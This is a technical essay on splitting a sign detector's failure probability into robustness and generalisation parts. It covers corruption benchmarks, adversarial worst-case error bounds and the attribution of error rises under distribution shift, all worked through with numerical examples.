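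The error rates are even more misleading. When hazy images are reclassified from normal to abnormal, both e_A and e_N fall, as if the detector had improved in all conditions. This happens because the detector misses 20% of the hazy images, a lower rate than for the other abnormal images but a higher rate than for the remaining normal ones. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. To compare two detectors, or two versions of one detector, an assessor must use the same dividing line between normal and abnormal images for both, and should preferably set it before anyone has seen the test results.

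### Inputs outside the ODD

Some inputs are neither normal nor abnormal in this scheme, because they lie outside the ODD. Pai treats the ODD as describing the set of inputs over which R is summed. If the detector's ODD excludes snow, an image of a snow-covered sign is left out of that sum, however often it snows at the airport. R is therefore the probability of failure for inputs within the ODD, which may differ from the probability of failure for all the images the camera takes.

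The failures come back into the sum only if the developers widen the ODD. Suppose that for every 20,000 images within the ODD, the camera also delivers 200 images of snow-covered signs, and the detector misses 150 of these. With snow in the ODD as an abnormal condition:

R(r) = 750 / 20,200 ≈ 0.037

R(g) = 1,520 / 20,200 ≈ 0.075

R = 2,270 / 20,200 ≈ 0.112

Moving the outer boundary therefore changes R itself, unlike moving the line between normal and abnormal inputs.

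Whether to widen the ODD depends on what the system is for. In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers never intended the system for cargo aircraft, or they overlooked a requirement and should raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers from service for this reason. The remedy may be to widen the range of an existing parameter or add a new one.

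If the ODD is left unchanged, the surrounding system has to keep inputs outside it away from the model. Kaakai and colleagues suggest filtering them out or switching to another function. Agogino and colleagues call a model's response to an input outside the ODD robust if it does not violate the requirement on the model's intended behaviour, which is a different test from whether the answer is correct. Adding these cases to R would mix two standards of failure, so it seems cleaner to include them in the failure probability of the whole system.

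### From two classes to many scenarios

Two classes are often too coarse to show where a model is weak. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, allow any number of scenarios. They define the risk of deploying a classifier as its average loss over both the inputs x and the disturbances δ that may affect them:

ρ = E[ℓ(f(x + δ))]

An assessor can estimate this separately for each scenario, such as city streets in rain, and combine the results:

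ρ = Σ αᵢ · ρᵢ, where the weights αᵢ add up to 1

Schwerdtner and colleagues call each ρᵢ a key risk indicator. With zero-one loss and two scenarios weighted π and 1 − π, this is the partition formula again.

Suppose that 600 of the detector's 1,000 abnormal images show fog and 400 show glare, and that it misses 420 and 180 of them respectively. Its error rates are then 0.70 in fog and 0.45 in glare:

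R = 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.45

= 0.076 + 0.021 + 0.009 = 0.106

The last two terms add up to the R(r) of 0.030. Fog contributes more than twice as much as glare, so the developers would probably do best to work on fog first.

The sum is a failure probability only if each weight is the probability of its scenario. Schwerdtner and colleagues did not weight the scenarios this way in their case study, which they describe as preliminary. They tested 20 networks that classify small photographs, using changes in brightness and contrast, artificial rain and fog, random noise and three kinds of attack. The separate indicators showed that adding noise and other variations to the training images helped against both random noise and attacks, whereas changing the loss function helped only against attacks.

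However, they calculated the final score as a plain average of all the indicators. For the sign detector, this would give (0.08 + 0.70 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.41, almost four times its actual R. Their indicators also measure how often a disturbance changes the network's answer, and a changed answer is not always wrong. A score like this can help rank networks, but it should not be used in a safety assessment that needs a failure probability.

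Finding the right weights is hardest for attacks. Schwerdtner and colleagues imagine a city where there is a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign to fool the classifier, but they do not explain where such a number could come from. For natural conditions, the weights can at least come from weather records. The framework also stores the loss for each tested image, so an assessor can change the weights and recalculate the risk for a foggier airport without running the network again.

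### Weighting by severity

Schwerdtner and colleagues intend the loss to measure damage as well as error. In their example, failing to detect a pedestrian matters more if the system also predicts that the road there is clear. Signs missed by the sign detector are likewise probably more dangerous in fog than in clear weather, because fog impairs both the camera and the crew's own lookout, which is the main safeguard in Pai's system.

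Suppose an assessor decides that a miss in fog is five times as bad as any other miss. The weighted sum is:

0.076 + 5 × 0.021 + 0.009 = 0.190

This is an expected damage and can no longer be read as a probability. Its size depends on the units used for damage. If an ordinary miss counted as 10 and a miss in fog as 50, the result would be 1.90.

Dividing by the average weight, 0.95 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.12, brings the figure back between 0 and 1. The result, about 0.170, is the detector's failure probability at a different airport, where about 13% of images show fog instead of 3%.

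Aviation safety assessments instead account for severity in the limit on failure probability. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) lists five categories of failure condition, based on the consequences for the aircraft, its crew and its passengers: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no effect. Pai explains that the permitted probability decreases as severity increases. An assessor who also multiplied the failure probability by a severity weight would therefore count severity twice, and a weight of five would make the requirement five times as strict as intended.

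If misses in fog have more serious consequences, the assessor can treat them as a separate failure condition with its own, stricter limit. The assessor then uses the contribution from fog, 0.021, unweighted in the calculation for that condition, and the other 0.085 in the calculation for the less severe condition.

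## Dividing failures by comparison with an undisturbed input

An assessor can compare each abnormal image with the same scene in clear conditions to exclude from R(r) any misses unrelated to fog or glare. A miss then belongs to R(r) only if the detector would have found the sign in the clear image.

Let z be the undisturbed input and c(z) the input that the model actually receives. For a normal image the two are identical. If y is the correct answer to both, the parts are:

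R(r) = Pr(f(z) = y and f(c(z)) ≠ y)

R(g) = Pr(f(z) ≠ y and f(c(z)) ≠ y)

Every failure in use meets exactly one of these conditions, so the parts add up to R.

The detector misses the sign in 600 of the 1,000 abnormal images. Suppose it would miss 80 of those 600 signs in clear conditions too. The 1,520 misses on normal images all go to R(g), because those images have no disturbance to remove:

R(r) = 520 / 20,000 = 0.026

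R(g) = (1,520 + 80) / 20,000 = 0.080

R = 0.026 + 0.080 = 0.106

The total is the same as before, but 0.004 has moved from R(r) to R(g).

This paired definition is less sensitive to where the assessor draws the line between normal and abnormal. Suppose 1,000 of the normal images show a little dirt on the lens, which doesn't affect the detector, and the detector misses the sign in 80 of them. If the assessor sorted failures by kind of input, reclassifying the 1,000 images as abnormal would raise R(r) by 0.004. Under the paired definition, R(r) would stay the same, because the detector would also miss those 80 signs with a clean lens.

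The drawback is that nobody can photograph one scene in fog and in clear air at the same moment. Developers can add artificial fog to clear images, but then c is only a model of fog. The definition works best for common corruptions, which *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes as changes to an image's appearance that leave its meaning intact. Some abnormal inputs, such as a No Entry sign of an unfamiliar design, have no obvious undisturbed counterpart, so missing one counts towards R(g) by default.

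### Images that a disturbance corrects

Fog can occasionally help. It might soften a hard shadow across a sign, so that the detector finds the sign in fog but would miss it in sunshine. Suppose fog or glare helps in this way in 30 of the 400 abnormal images where the detector succeeds:

| Abnormal images | Found when clear | Missed when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Found in fog or glare | 370 | 30 |
| Missed in fog or glare | 520 | 80 |

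The gross count of harm is 520 images, which gives R(r) = 0.026. Subtracting the 30 corrected images leaves a net count of 490, which gives 490 / 20,000 = 0.0245. With the net count, the remainder is 0.0815, the error the detector would have if every image were clear.

Both versions add up to R, but they suit different purposes. An engineer estimating the effect of a perfect fog-removing filter needs the net figure, because the filter would prevent 520 misses and cause 30 new ones. An assessor who wants R(r) to be the probability of a kind of failure needs the gross figure, because the net figure can be negative, and it is zero when a disturbance breaks 300 answers and corrects another 300.

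The net figure is much easier to obtain because it requires only two error rates, here 0.60 in fog or glare and 0.11 in clear conditions. The gross figure requires matched pairs of images. An assessor with just the two rates could conclude only that the gross count is between 490 and 600.

Researchers who measure robustness often use a gross count, though not always deliberately. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared methods of training image classifiers to withstand random noise. Their measure is a rate among the images that the classifier gets right when undisturbed, and they found that the code for an earlier method had included the others. They call keeping a wrong answer under noise being "robustly wrong" and do not count it as robustness. For the detector, the rate would be 520 / 890 = 0.58, and an assessor would have to multiply it by 0.89 and by the abnormal share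 of 0.05 to get back to 0.026.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) also defines a flip probability, which is how often a small change to an image changes the model's answer. Comparing each abnormal image with its clear version in this way gives 550 flips, made up of the 520 spoiled images and the 30 corrected ones. With more than two classes, a switch from one wrong answer to another would also count. A flip probability therefore measures how steady a model's answers are and cannot be a part of R.

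### Relative corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a widely used test of corruption robustness. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. For each type c, they add up a model's error rates E(s, c) over the five severities s, then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, to get the corruption error. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that they divide by AlexNet's sum because some corruptions make images much harder to classify than others.

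A model with few errors on clean images will tend to have a low corruption error even if corruption hurts it badly. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

relative corruption error = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] for AlexNet

The numerator of the relative corruption error is the net increase in error under corruption. Suppose one level of fog and glare raises a newer detector's error from 0.08 to 0.60 and an older detector's from 0.20 to 0.70. The newer detector's corruption error is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86, so it looks better. But its relative corruption error is 0.52 / 0.50 = 1.04, because the weather raises its error slightly more.

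Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. The error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, a later design. The average corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, fell to 76.7. The relative measure hardly improved, and their results suggest it got slightly worse. Most of the apparent progress in robustness therefore came from better accuracy on clean images.

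A safety assessment has to omit the division by AlexNet's rise in error, because a ratio of two rises in error is not a probability. The benchmark also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of corruption robustness weights them by approximate real-world frequency. The undivided rise in error is still useful. Multiplying the detector's rise of 0.52 by the abnormal share of 0.05 gives 0.026 again, provided that fog and glare never turn a wrong output into a right one and the clear versions of the abnormal images are as easy for the detector as the normal images.

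### Worst-case error as a sum of two parts

A comparison with the undisturbed input also underlies the best-known split in research on adversarial attacks. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the worst-case error. With x itself among the permitted neighbours U(x), an input counts towards that error in one of two ways:

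- The model is wrong on x itself. The probability of this is the natural error.
- The model is right on x but wrong somewhere else in U(x). The probability of this is the boundary error, since such an input lies close to the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes.

No input can do both, so:

worst-case error = natural error + boundary error

On the 20,000 test images as they are, fog included, the natural error is R = 0.106. Suppose every pixel may change slightly, and that for 4,000 of the 17,880 signs the detector finds, some allowed change would make it miss the sign. The boundary error is then 4,000 / 20,000 = 0.20, and the worst-case error is 0.306.

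The equation looks like Pai's but splits a different total. Pai splits R, which is only one of the two terms on the right here. Entering the boundary error as R(r) would give a remainder of 0.106 − 0.20 = −0.094, but a probability cannot be negative. The 4,000 images are failures only if one of the damaging changes occurs.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tension between the two parts with a one-dimensional example. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line is divided into short intervals of width ε, and the correct answer alternates between negative and positive from one interval to the next. A disturbance may move an input by up to ε. They compare two classifiers:

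| | Natural error | Boundary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All-positive classifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives the correct answer in every interval, so its natural error is zero. But every input is within ε of a neighbouring interval where the classifier gives the opposite answer, so an attacker can change any answer and the worst-case error is one. The all-positive classifier is wrong on half the inputs, and no disturbance can change its answers, so its worst-case error is only one half.

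The example shows that U(x) was badly chosen, not that accuracy and robustness must conflict. With ε = 0.1, an input can move from 0.25 to 0.35, which is in an interval where the correct answer is positive. The Bayes-optimal classifier correctly answers "positive" there, but this counts towards the worst-case error because the answer is still compared with the correct one for 0.25. If no allowed disturbance changed the correct answer, a classifier that was right everywhere would have a worst-case error of zero.

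### A bound on the average error

The worst-case error is still useful to an assessor as an upper limit. Suppose each input x reaches the model in some disturbed version x′, and two conditions hold: x′ is always in U(x), and the correct answer is still y. If the model gets x′ wrong, then U(x) contains at least one input that it gets wrong, namely x′. So for every input:

1[f(x′) ≠ y] ≤ max of 1[f(u) ≠ y] over all u in U(x)

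Averaging both sides over the operating distribution gives:

average error on disturbed inputs ≤ worst-case error

The same argument, restricted to inputs that the model gets right when undisturbed, shows that the paired R(r) cannot exceed the boundary error. Neither result requires knowing how often each disturbance occurs, which is an advantage because assessors often lack those frequencies.

To use the bound, the assessor needs a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case error. Verification software can sometimes prove that no allowed disturbance of a given image produces a wrong answer. If it proves this for 13,000 of the 20,000 images, the worst-case error on the test set is at most 7,000 / 20,000 = 0.35. The true figure in the example is 0.306, so the certified bound is conservative.

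An attack, by contrast, can underestimate the worst-case error. Suppose it finds a damaging change for only 3,000 of the 4,000 vulnerable images. Adding the 2,120 images that the detector misses even without an attack gives 5,120 / 20,000 = 0.256, which is only a lower limit on the worst-case error. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that this may not lead to the most damaging disturbance, or even to one close to it.

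One network in *PRBench* got 33% of its test images right under a 20-step gradient attack, but none under a different 20-step attack.

A certified bound can also be far too high to be useful. *PRBench* includes networks that sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which alters each training image to try to make the network misclassify it, then trains the network on the altered image. The last column gives results for random noise of up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

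| Training | Error, undisturbed | Error under the strongest attacks | Correct answers lost to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.15% | 100% | 2.36% |
| Adversarial | 16.17% | 53.66% | 0.37% |

For the network with ordinary training, the worst-case error is 100%, so the bound is true but uninformative. The network's error on noisy images is at most about 7.4%, which is the 5.15% of images it gets wrong even without noise plus 2.36% of the rest.

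Worst-case error would also mislead an assessor choosing between the two networks for a camera with random noise. It favours the adversarially trained network, which has an error of 16% even without noise. That network could match the other's 7.4% only if noise corrected more than half of its wrong answers, which is implausible when noise changes so few of its right ones.

The condition that x′ lies in U(x) is also strict, because researchers usually define U(x) to allow only a small change to each pixel. This covers sensor noise but not thick fog, so such a certificate would not apply if the assessor treated the detector's foggy images as disturbed versions of clear ones.

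### Disturbances that change the correct answer

The bound fails if a disturbance changes the correct answer. For example, a classifier that always answers "positive" has zero worst-case error for any U(x) if "positive" is correct for every undisturbed input. But if disturbances move every input to a place where the correct answer is "negative", the classifier is wrong every time.

When a truck passes in front of a sign, the correct answer for the sign detector depends on what the label describes. If the label describes the image, which no longer shows the sign, the correct answer changes from "sign" to "no sign". If it describes the scene, where the sign is still present, the correct answer stays the same and the detector fails, although no detector could have succeeded.

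A safety assessment should probably use the label for the scene, because the aircraft is still approaching a restricted area. The paired definition then applies without difficulty, and R(r) includes some failures that no training could prevent. Developers who want to compare training methods may prefer to leave such images out.

A test set with a sign in every image has a related weakness, because a detector that always reported a sign would have an R, a boundary error and a worst-case error of zero. None of these measures can reveal this fault unless the test set also includes images without signs.

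### Deliberate attackers

The paired definition measures how often a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one. For attacks, this frequency isn't stable, because attackers adapt to the model. If developers make a detector harder to fool, some attackers will give up and others will look for a different method, so past attacks are a poor guide to R(r) for the new version.

An assessor could try to get around this with the worst-case error. Suppose an attacker interferes with a share a of the inputs, picked at random, and stays within U(x). Then:

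failure probability ≤ (1 − a) · R + a · worst-case error

With a = 0.001, R = 0.106 and a worst-case error of 0.306, the limit is about 0.1062. Attacks seem to add almost nothing.

This is falsely reassuring because attackers do not pick their targets at random. The worst-case error of 0.306 means that an attacker can cause a miss in about 31% of images, including those the detector misses anyway. An attacker who can search the airport for a vulnerable sign needs to find only one, and an attack on that sign may succeed every time. The attacker can also wait until a miss would be especially dangerous. A sticker on the sign would appear in all twelve images that the system examines before it decides, but Pai's calculation treats the misses in those images as independent.

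In other respects, the worst-case error assumes too capable an attacker, one who can compute a separate disturbance for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich give another common formula, in which the same disturbance is applied to every image, like a sticker on the camera lens. The resulting error cannot exceed the worst-case error. A real attacker's abilities may fall between these two cases, or the attacker may ignore the limits of U(x), for example by hanging a sheet over the sign.

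For these reasons, it seems better to exclude deliberate attacks from R(r) and assess them separately by what an attacker with given means could achieve, which does not depend on how often anyone attacks.

### Worst-case error in training and in use

Developers can reduce worst-case error on their training images, but much of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. In *PRBench*, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted a gradient attack on 49% of test images, and its rate on training images was 25 percentage points higher. The gap for random noise was about 11 points.

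Part of this gap comes from robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the error under attack keeps falling on the training images but eventually starts to rise on the test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, where the effect is fairly mild when training allows disturbances of 2/255 and becomes more severe at larger sizes, up to 8/255. *Robust Alignment* (2026) notes that the rise in test error can be sudden, for example when the training procedure first reduces its step size.

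A small gap can again be uninformative. The network with ordinary training had a gap of zero under the gradient attack because the attack succeeded on nearly every image in both sets.

Researchers have recently tried to explain the gap with several theoretical results. *PRBench* gives an upper bound for adversarial training that contains a term 4βγ + 2L, where γ is the size of the allowed disturbance and β and L describe how sensitive the network is to changes in its inputs and parameters. The bound grows with γ, in line with the experiments, and with the number of training steps, but it does not shrink to zero as the training set grows. The term also stays positive when γ is zero and adversarial training reduces to ordinary training, so the bound must be loose there. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives the same dependence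 on disturbance size and training steps for networks of cooperating learners. Its proof covers only convex losses, which rules out deep networks, and its experiments use logistic regression.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower bound instead, so their result shows when a gap is unavoidable. They use squared error. Let σ² be the error that no model can avoid because the answers are noisy, R̂₀ the training error without disturbances, and ρ the size of the allowed disturbance. L now stands for the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. Then:

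worst-case gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂₀ + Lρ)²

The worst-case error in use is at least as large as the ordinary error, which is at least σ². On the training data, a disturbance moves the output by at most Lρ, so the worst-case error there is at most (√R̂₀ + Lρ)². With σ² = 0.04, R̂₀ = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap between the two worst-case errors is at least 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175.

The bound reflects the fact that a model has memorised some of the noise if it fits its training data more closely than the noise should allow. The bound falls as ρ grows, reaching zero at Lρ = 0.1 in the example, so it does not explain why larger disturbances make overfitting worse. More and colleagues present no experiments and leave the extension to the usual classification losses for future work.

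Other results appear to disagree about how much data robustness requires. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, bound the worst-case error using a stricter loss on the training data, which is zero only if the model is right by a wide margin. They need a number of examples of the same order as for ordinary error. *Robust Alignment* studies a simple case with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, and concludes that reaching the same low error under disturbance takes more labelled examples. The difficulty increases with the number of dimensions (for images, the number of pixels), though unlabelled examples can take the place of the extra labelled ones.

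The two results are compatible. Bertolace and colleagues show how much data it takes for the training figure to be a trustworthy limit, though that limit may be high. *Robust Alignment* is about how much data it takes to make the error low. Applying the limit to a deep network also requires a value for how fast the network's output can change, and More and colleagues note that a tight value is hard to compute.

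*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for a simplified model of the networks now common in image recognition. Under its assumptions, the worst-case error on new data exceeds the ordinary error only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and the complexity of the model. That excess is the boundary error, so the result also limits the paired R(r), as long as real disturbances stay within the allowed size and don't change the correct answer. One assumption is that the data are generated in a particular way, and nobody can check that this holds for airport images.

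An assessor can proceed before this theory improves, because once the model is fixed, its average worst-case loss on new test images obeys the same sampling inequality as its ordinary error. If the assessor has certificates for 20,000 independent test images, the size of the training gap no longer matters. Attacks alone give only a lower limit on the loss, and testing more images only makes that limit more precise.

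## Splitting the rise in error when operating conditions change

The definitions so far divide the error under a single operating distribution. If the sign detector moves to a foggier airport and its error rises, an assessor will also want to know why, and the quantity to divide is then a difference:

rise in error = R_new − R_old

The detector itself has not changed, so the whole rise comes from distribution shift.

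### Which inputs occur, and which answers are correct

The probability P(x, y) in the definition of R equals P(x) · P(y | x). Covariate shift changes only P(x), while concept shift changes P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct answer for input x. For example, if a regulator decides that a red-and-white board no longer marks a restricted area, images of the board look the same as before, but the correct answer is now "no sign", so a detector that still reports a sign is wrong.

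Concept shift cannot occur in the detector's test set, because every image contains a sign and the correct answer is always the same. If the detector starts to miss more signs in normal images, the normal images must have changed, perhaps because the signs are further away. An assessor who records only whether each image is normal or abnormal will see this covariate shift as a higher error rate among normal images. The calculation below therefore separates a change in the mix of normal and abnormal images from a change in the error rates within those classes, which is not quite the same as separating covariate shift from concept shift.

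### Two causes and two orders of calculation

At the new airport, 10% of images are abnormal instead of 5%, and the error rate on normal images is 0.10 instead of 0.08. The error rate on abnormal images stays at 0.60. The partition formula gives R for the old and new conditions, and for two imaginary airports, one with only the first change and one with only the second.

| Conditions | Abnormal share | Error, abnormal | Error, normal | R |
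|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.106 |
| Only the mix changes | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| Only the error rate changes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| New | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.150 |

The total rise is 0.044. If the assessor changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 0.132 − 0.106 = 0.026 and the error rate for the other 0.018. If the assessor changes the error rate first, the error rate accounts for 0.125 − 0.106 = 0.019 and the mix for the other 0.025.

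The results differ because the error added by replacing a normal image with an abnormal one depends on the detector's error rate on normal images. The gap between the abnormal and normal error rates is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52 at the old rates and 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 at the new ones. Multiplying each gap by the change of 0.05 in the abnormal share gives 0.026 and 0.025.

A discrepancy of 0.001 hardly matters, but when the changes are larger, their order can determine which cause looks more important. Suppose the abnormal share had risen to 50% and the error on normal images to 0.30, for a total rise in error of 0.344. Changing the mix first attributes 0.234 to the mix and 0.110 to the error rate. In the other order, the mix accounts for 0.135 and the error rate for 0.209.

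A common remedy is to average over all possible orders. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value, and use it to share out a joint gain among players who contributed to it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, treat each distribution that may have changed as a player. They calculate how much the model's performance changes when only a given set of players has moved to the new conditions, then average each player's added effect over every order of joining. With two causes this is a plain average:

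mix: (0.026 + 0.025) / 2 = 0.0255

error rate: (0.018 + 0.019) / 2 = 0.0185

The average treats the causes alike, and the parts still add up to 0.044. It requires a value for every combination of causes, and ten causes have 1,024 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many causes.

Other methods fix the order. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) changes the inputs first and then the relation between inputs and outcomes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit-scoring models, tests for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the remaining gap to degradation of the model. For the sign detector, "degradation" would be a misleading name for the remaining 0.018, because the network is identical at both airports.

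For a safety assessment, changing the mix first seems more useful than averaging. An assessor who knows the new airport's weather records can calculate the 0.132 from the old test results before the detector is used there. Only new tests could have revealed the remaining 0.018. The assessor is unlikely to need the averaged figures of 0.0255 and 0.0185.

None of these figures equals the change in R(r) or R(g). R(r) rises from 0.030 to 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060, and R(g) from 0.076 to 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090. R(r) rises by 0.030, but the changed mix accounts for at most 0.026 of the total rise in error, because the extra abnormal images replaced normal ones, some of which the detector would also have missed. That reduction in error is counted in R(g).

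### Comparing errors on shared inputs

An assessor who has individual images rather than two classes needs another way to separate the effects. Old and new error rates are comparable only for inputs that occur in both datasets. If the old data contain no snow, nobody can tell whether the detector's error on snowy images has changed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare error rates on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets.

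Their method also works with a summary of the input, such as whether an image is abnormal. With 20,000 images from each airport, the steps are:

1. Measure the error on both sets, which gives 0.106 and 0.150.
2. Pool the images and train a second classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the new airport. Of the 3,000 abnormal images, 2,000 are new, so the probability is 0.667. For normal images it is 18,000 / 37,000 = 0.486.
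3. Weight each old image by this probability, and each new image by the probability that it came from the old airport. (If the sets differ in size, the weights need a correction.) Abnormal images then make up 6.7% of both weighted sets.
4. Calculate the weighted errors, which are 0.115 for the old images and 0.134 for the new ones.
5. Subtract each figure from the next in the sequence 0.106, 0.115, 0.134, 0.150.

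The differences are 0.009, 0.019 and 0.016. The second compares the old and new error rates on the same mix of images, so it measures the effect of the change in error rates. The first and third measure the effect of the change in mix, first from the old airport to the shared distribution and then from the shared distribution to the new airport.

Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each term. A large first term means that inputs the model already found hard have become more frequent, and retraining on reweighted old data may be enough. A large middle term may call for new labelled data or additional input features. A large last term suggests that some inputs were rare or absent in the old data, so developers should collect more of them. They concede that the split between the first and last terms can be somewhat arbitrary. In the example, both terms concern the same fog and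 glare, so it is safer to combine them into a single figure of 0.025.

The analyst also has to choose the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues give alternatives, and report that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on which one they used. The method does not work if the two datasets have no inputs in common.

In one experiment, they trained a model to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had jobs, then applied it to Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The middle term accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the drop, the first for 0.8 and the last for 1.4, with standard errors of about one point or less in their simplest calculation. The relation between people's characteristics and employment therefore appears to differ between the states.

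Cai and colleagues had produced this difference on purpose by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The two states differed in education, which the first model was not given, and this largely explained what had looked like a changed relation. The same can happen if an assessor of the sign detector does not record the distance to the sign.

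A second experiment shows that reducing one term may only increase another. Cai and colleagues trained networks to classify land use in satellite images from before 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that trains a network to produce similar internal features for old and new images.

| Part of the accuracy drop, in percentage points | Ordinary training | DANN |
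|---|---|---|
| Features: old to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and answers | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features: shared to new | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN cut the loss due to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But its features then predicted the correct answers less well on the new images, and it was no more accurate on them than ordinary training.

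### The same shift from different sources

Even a perfect calculation cannot always identify the cause of a rise in error from the data alone. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts y as φx and is scored by squared error. In one case x causes y, and the average of x moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other y causes x, and the average of y moves by the same amount. The loss rises by (1 − φ)² · (μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, although the rise would naturally be attributed to x in the first and to y in the second. Their method therefore requires the user to supply a causal diagram, and assumes that all variables in it are observed.

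Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much a wrong assumption about why data changed can distort an estimate of a model's performance. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Customers' recorded activity may fall because they are listening less, or because a fault in the data pipeline set some records to zero. They simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's new F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without the correct answers for the new data. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Another, optimal transport, assumes that the customers are the same but their records have been altered. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

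| What changed | Assume no change in score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for one cause but does worse than assuming no change for the other. With faulty records, importance weighting gives extra weight to old customers who were truly inactive. Those customers were more likely to cancel than the active customers whose records the fault had set to zero. When both causes were present, neither method did better than assuming no change.

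An airport operator has a similar problem when the camera's images lose contrast, because the cause could be fog or a deteriorating lens. Giving more weight to low-contrast images in the old test set would be reasonable for fog but could be quite wrong for the lens, since the detector may perform differently on two images of equal contrast if one shows fog and the other was taken through a bad lens. The remedies also differ, since replacing a lens costs less than replacing a network. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the pipeline itself for faults and reproducing both changes on old labelled data, which generally improved their estimates.

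### Groups hidden by the average

A small rise in average error can hide a large rise for some group of inputs. At the new airport, the detector misses 1,800 of the 18,000 normal images, 360 more than at the old error rate of 0.08. If all the extra misses fall on 900 images taken near a newly lit taxiway, the error rate on those images has risen from 0.08 to 0.48, while the rate on the other normal images is still 0.08.

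Singh and colleagues test for such groups directly. The user sets a minimum group size and the smallest rise in error that matters. The first test checks whether error has risen by more than this in any sufficiently large group, separately for changed inputs and for changed outcomes. If it has, further tests check whether a change in one or a few variables would explain the rise. A yes-or-no test needs less data than an estimate of every group's error, which helps when labelled images from the new airport are scarce.

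The later tests flag a variable as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out. With few data, many explanations will remain, so an expert still has to find the real cause. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, also search for a small set of responsible variables, but only for concept shift and in tabular data. For the sign detector, either method would have to use recorded conditions such as lighting and distance, because individual pixels explain nothing on their own.

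### Bounds on the error under new conditions

All these methods need at least some data from the new conditions, and most need correct answers for them. Learning theorists have tried to do without the answers by bounding the new error. The best-known results come from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier:

R_new ≤ R_old + d₁ + labelling difference

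Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The labelling difference is how far the correct answers differ between the old and new conditions, averaged over whichever input distribution gives the smaller average.

If only the abnormal share changes, from 5% to 10%, the probability of any set of images changes by at most 0.05, so d₁ is twice that, 0.10. The labelling difference is zero because every image contains a sign. The bound on the new error is 0.106 + 0.10 = 0.206, and the actual error is 0.132. If the abnormal share instead falls from 5% to zero, d₁ and the bound are the same, but the error drops to 0.080. A distance between distributions is never negative and does not depend on whether the change helps or harms the detector, so d₁ cannot be the part of the new error due to shift.

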